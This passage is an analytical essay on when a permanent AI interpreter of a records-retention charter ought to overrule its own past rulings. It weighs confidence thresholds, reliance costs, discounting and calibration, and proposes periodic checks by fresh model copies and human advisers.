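Let R be 50 and h be 1. If the rule will stand for 20 years, p would have to exceed 1.75, which is impossible, so no amount of confidence justifies the change. The threshold falls to 0.75 if the rule will stand for 100 years and to 0.525 if it will stand for 1,000.

The cost of replacing some software matters much less when the alternative is a thousand years of wrong rulings. But this doesn't mean a permanent interpreter should overrule itself whenever it is 53% sure that an earlier ruling was wrong.

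Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced and the interpreter reviews the question every ten years. Its confidence in the rival reading varies from review to review, normally distributed around 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points. If it changes the rule whenever that confidence exceeds 52.5%, it will do so at about 31% of its reviews, or about 31 times in 1,000 years. Those reversals would cause a total loss of about 1,540. Even keeping a wrong rule for the whole period would cause a loss of only 1,000.

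The test fails here because the interpreter assumed that each new rule would last 1,000 years. Although the interpreter is permanent, its average rule lasts about 32 years. If it had used 32 years in the formula, it would have made none of these changes.

The interpreter could require a margin above the threshold, or require its confidence to stay above the threshold for several reviews. If its confidence varies independently from one review to the next, the results are:

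| When the interpreter changes the rule | Expected reversals in 1,000 years | Expected cost of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Above 52.5% at one review | 31 | 1,540 |
| Above 60% at one review | 2.3 | 110 |
| Above 52.5% at three reviews in a row | 2.1 | 105 |

Both precautions work well against random variation. But a 60% requirement would block a change if the interpreter's confidence stayed at 58%, even though that change would be worth 110 over 1,000 years. Requiring three reviews in a row would delay it by only twenty years. A modest margin with repeated confirmation therefore seems better than a very high threshold.

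Removing the variation would be better still. An interpreter that learned nothing between reviews should average its readings instead of acting on the latest. And if a rational interpreter expected its confidence to fall back to 50%, its confidence would already be 50%.

Overruling is easier to justify early, when people have had little time to rely on the ruling. Suppose the harm from changing a ruling grows by 1 each year until it reaches 50. After three years it is only 3, so even with a 20-year horizon the interpreter needs a probability of just 0.575 to overrule itself. After fifty years, with the same horizon, no probability is high enough. This is a good reason to schedule a full second hearing within a few years of every important ruling, as long as the interpreter tells people beforehand that the ruling is provisional. People may then delay their investments, but those investments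 would make a mistake harder to correct.

### What the simple test leaves out

The arithmetic weights distant harm the same as harm today, whereas economists usually discount future costs. At a discount rate of 2% a year, an endless series of yearly harms counts only as much as fifty years of undiscounted ones, and the required probability rises to 1. At 1% it is 0.75, and at 0.1% it is 0.525. Permanence therefore makes little difference unless the discount rate is very low.

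A low discount rate seems right because the charter doesn't give patients weaker rights for being born later. But the interpreter should allow for the chance that the question will stop mattering. If there is a 1% chance each year that people will stop keeping records, the rule has an expected life of about 100 years, even if the interpreter lasts much longer.

The test also ignores what the interpreter may learn later. Suppose the founders left letters explaining the charter, sealed for thirty years, that will show for certain which reading is right. If the interpreter waits and the new reading turns out to be right, it will have suffered 30 units of harm and must then pay 50 to change the rule. If it changes the rule now and the old reading turns out to be right, it will have suffered the same harm and must pay 50 to change back, on top of the 50 it has already spent. Changing now is worthwhile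 only if

p × (30 + 50) > 50 + (1 − p) × (30 + 50),

or p > 0.8125. An interpreter that was 60% confident should wait for the letters, even though the 1,000-year calculation would have told it to act.

The old reading may also not be wrong. If both limits fall within Nelson's reasonable range, keeping the old one does no harm in the relevant sense. Suppose there is a 50% chance that both are acceptable, a 40% chance that only the new one is and a 10% chance that only the old one is. Over 100 years, the expected gain from changing is (0.4 − 0.1) × 100, or 30, which is less than the loss of 50 from changing. If the interpreter ignored the possibility that both were acceptable, it would put the chances at 80% for the new limit and 20% for the old, calculate a gain of 60 and overrule itself.

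The two possible mistakes may also do unequal harm, because a hospital can't restore an erased record. If wrongly shortening the limit would do three times as much harm as wrongly keeping it, the required probability over 1,000 years rises from 0.525 to about 0.76.

The cost of change isn't fixed either. Five years' notice might reduce it from 50 to 10 by letting hospitals replace their software when they would have done so anyway. Over 100 years, the required probability would then fall from 0.75 to about 0.55, even after subtracting the five-year delay. But a reversal may also lead people to doubt rulings on other subjects. *Institutions*, a set of working notes for an economic model of precedent, makes the point that constant revision stops lawmakers, lower courts and private parties from relying on doctrine. A tenth reversal may therefore cost more than the first.

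If the interpreter counts reliance, hospitals also have a reason to invest quickly in systems that would be expensive to change. In *Precedent and Reliance*, Kozel (2013) treats it as an open question why courts should protect reliance at all. The interpreter could reasonably count investments that people made after a ruling passed its second hearing, and give much less weight to those that hospitals rushed to make beforehand.

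The weakest figure in the test is p, because it is the interpreter's own estimate. If the interpreter is right only 60% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure, it should use 0.6. It could measure how often it is right on cases the founders decided themselves, if its makers kept some of those cases out of its training. Without something like that, it has no independent way to find out whether its confidence is accurate.

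### Checking the case law against a fresh reading

The interpreter could follow its past rulings in ordinary cases but check them periodically. For each check, it would start fresh copies of itself that had not seen the case law, give them the charter and the archive of evidence, and ask them a standard set of questions, such as how long a clinic may keep an ordinary record. It would reopen a question only if the copies' answers differed greatly from the case law and still did at later checks. It would then hear both sides, apply a test like the one above and give notice of any change.

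Requiring a large gap before overruling avoids too much disruption at once. *Originalism, Popular Sovereignty, and Reverse Stare Decisis* warns that enforcing the US Constitution's original meaning with no allowance for precedent would probably reverse countless decisions and do unacceptable harm to the rule of law. A permanent interpreter with millions of rulings could do even more harm if it corrected every small discrepancy.

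The procedure should catch most drift, as well as a one-off mistake in an early case. If a series of small extensions had moved the limit to 70 days, the fresh copies would still answer 50. The procedure works better than pulling every ruling slightly back towards the text, because people can rely on the case law between reviews and see any change coming.

A review every ten years could come much too late, though. If each ruling moved the limit a tenth of a day further, 100 rulings would move it ten days, and an interpreter that hears a million cases a year could make that many in an hour. The interpreter should instead start a review after it has extended a rule a set number of times.

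If the interpreter reopens a question only when its fresh reading differs from the case law by at least five days, smaller errors will remain. For example, if the case law is off by four days and cases are spread evenly between 0 and 100 days, the interpreter will decide 40,000 of every million cases wrongly and never review the rule. It could use a lower threshold where there are more cases, but its fresh readings may not be accurate enough to justify that.

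In the earlier example of correlated errors, the average of twenty readings was typically off by 5.4 days. Suppose the case law is exactly right on many provisions, perhaps because early witnesses explained them. If the average errors are normally distributed, a five-day threshold would flag about 35% of those correct rules for reopening, and a ten-day threshold about 6%. Most of the error is common to all the copies, so the disagreement with those rules would probably look just as stable at the next review.

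When fresh copies disagree with an old ruling, either side could be mistaken, so the interpreter should find out why they disagree before overruling anything. The old ruling is probably better if it cites a founder's testimony that the copies overlooked. If it rests only on a comparison with the previous case, the fresh reading is probably better.

The procedure can't detect a mistake that the case law and the fresh readings share. If both put the limit at 70 days when the charter requires 50, the interpreter has no gap to investigate. Every review would seem to confirm the 70-day limit and might make the interpreter more confident in it.

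Only evidence from outside the interpreter could reveal such a mistake. Cases the founders decided might do so, but only on questions they had thought of. Readers with different training could advise the interpreter without power to overrule it. Other AI models may share its misreading, so at least some of these advisers should be people. The interpreter would still decide whether their disagreement was a good reason to reopen the question, using the same understanding of "necessary" that had produced the 70-day limit.
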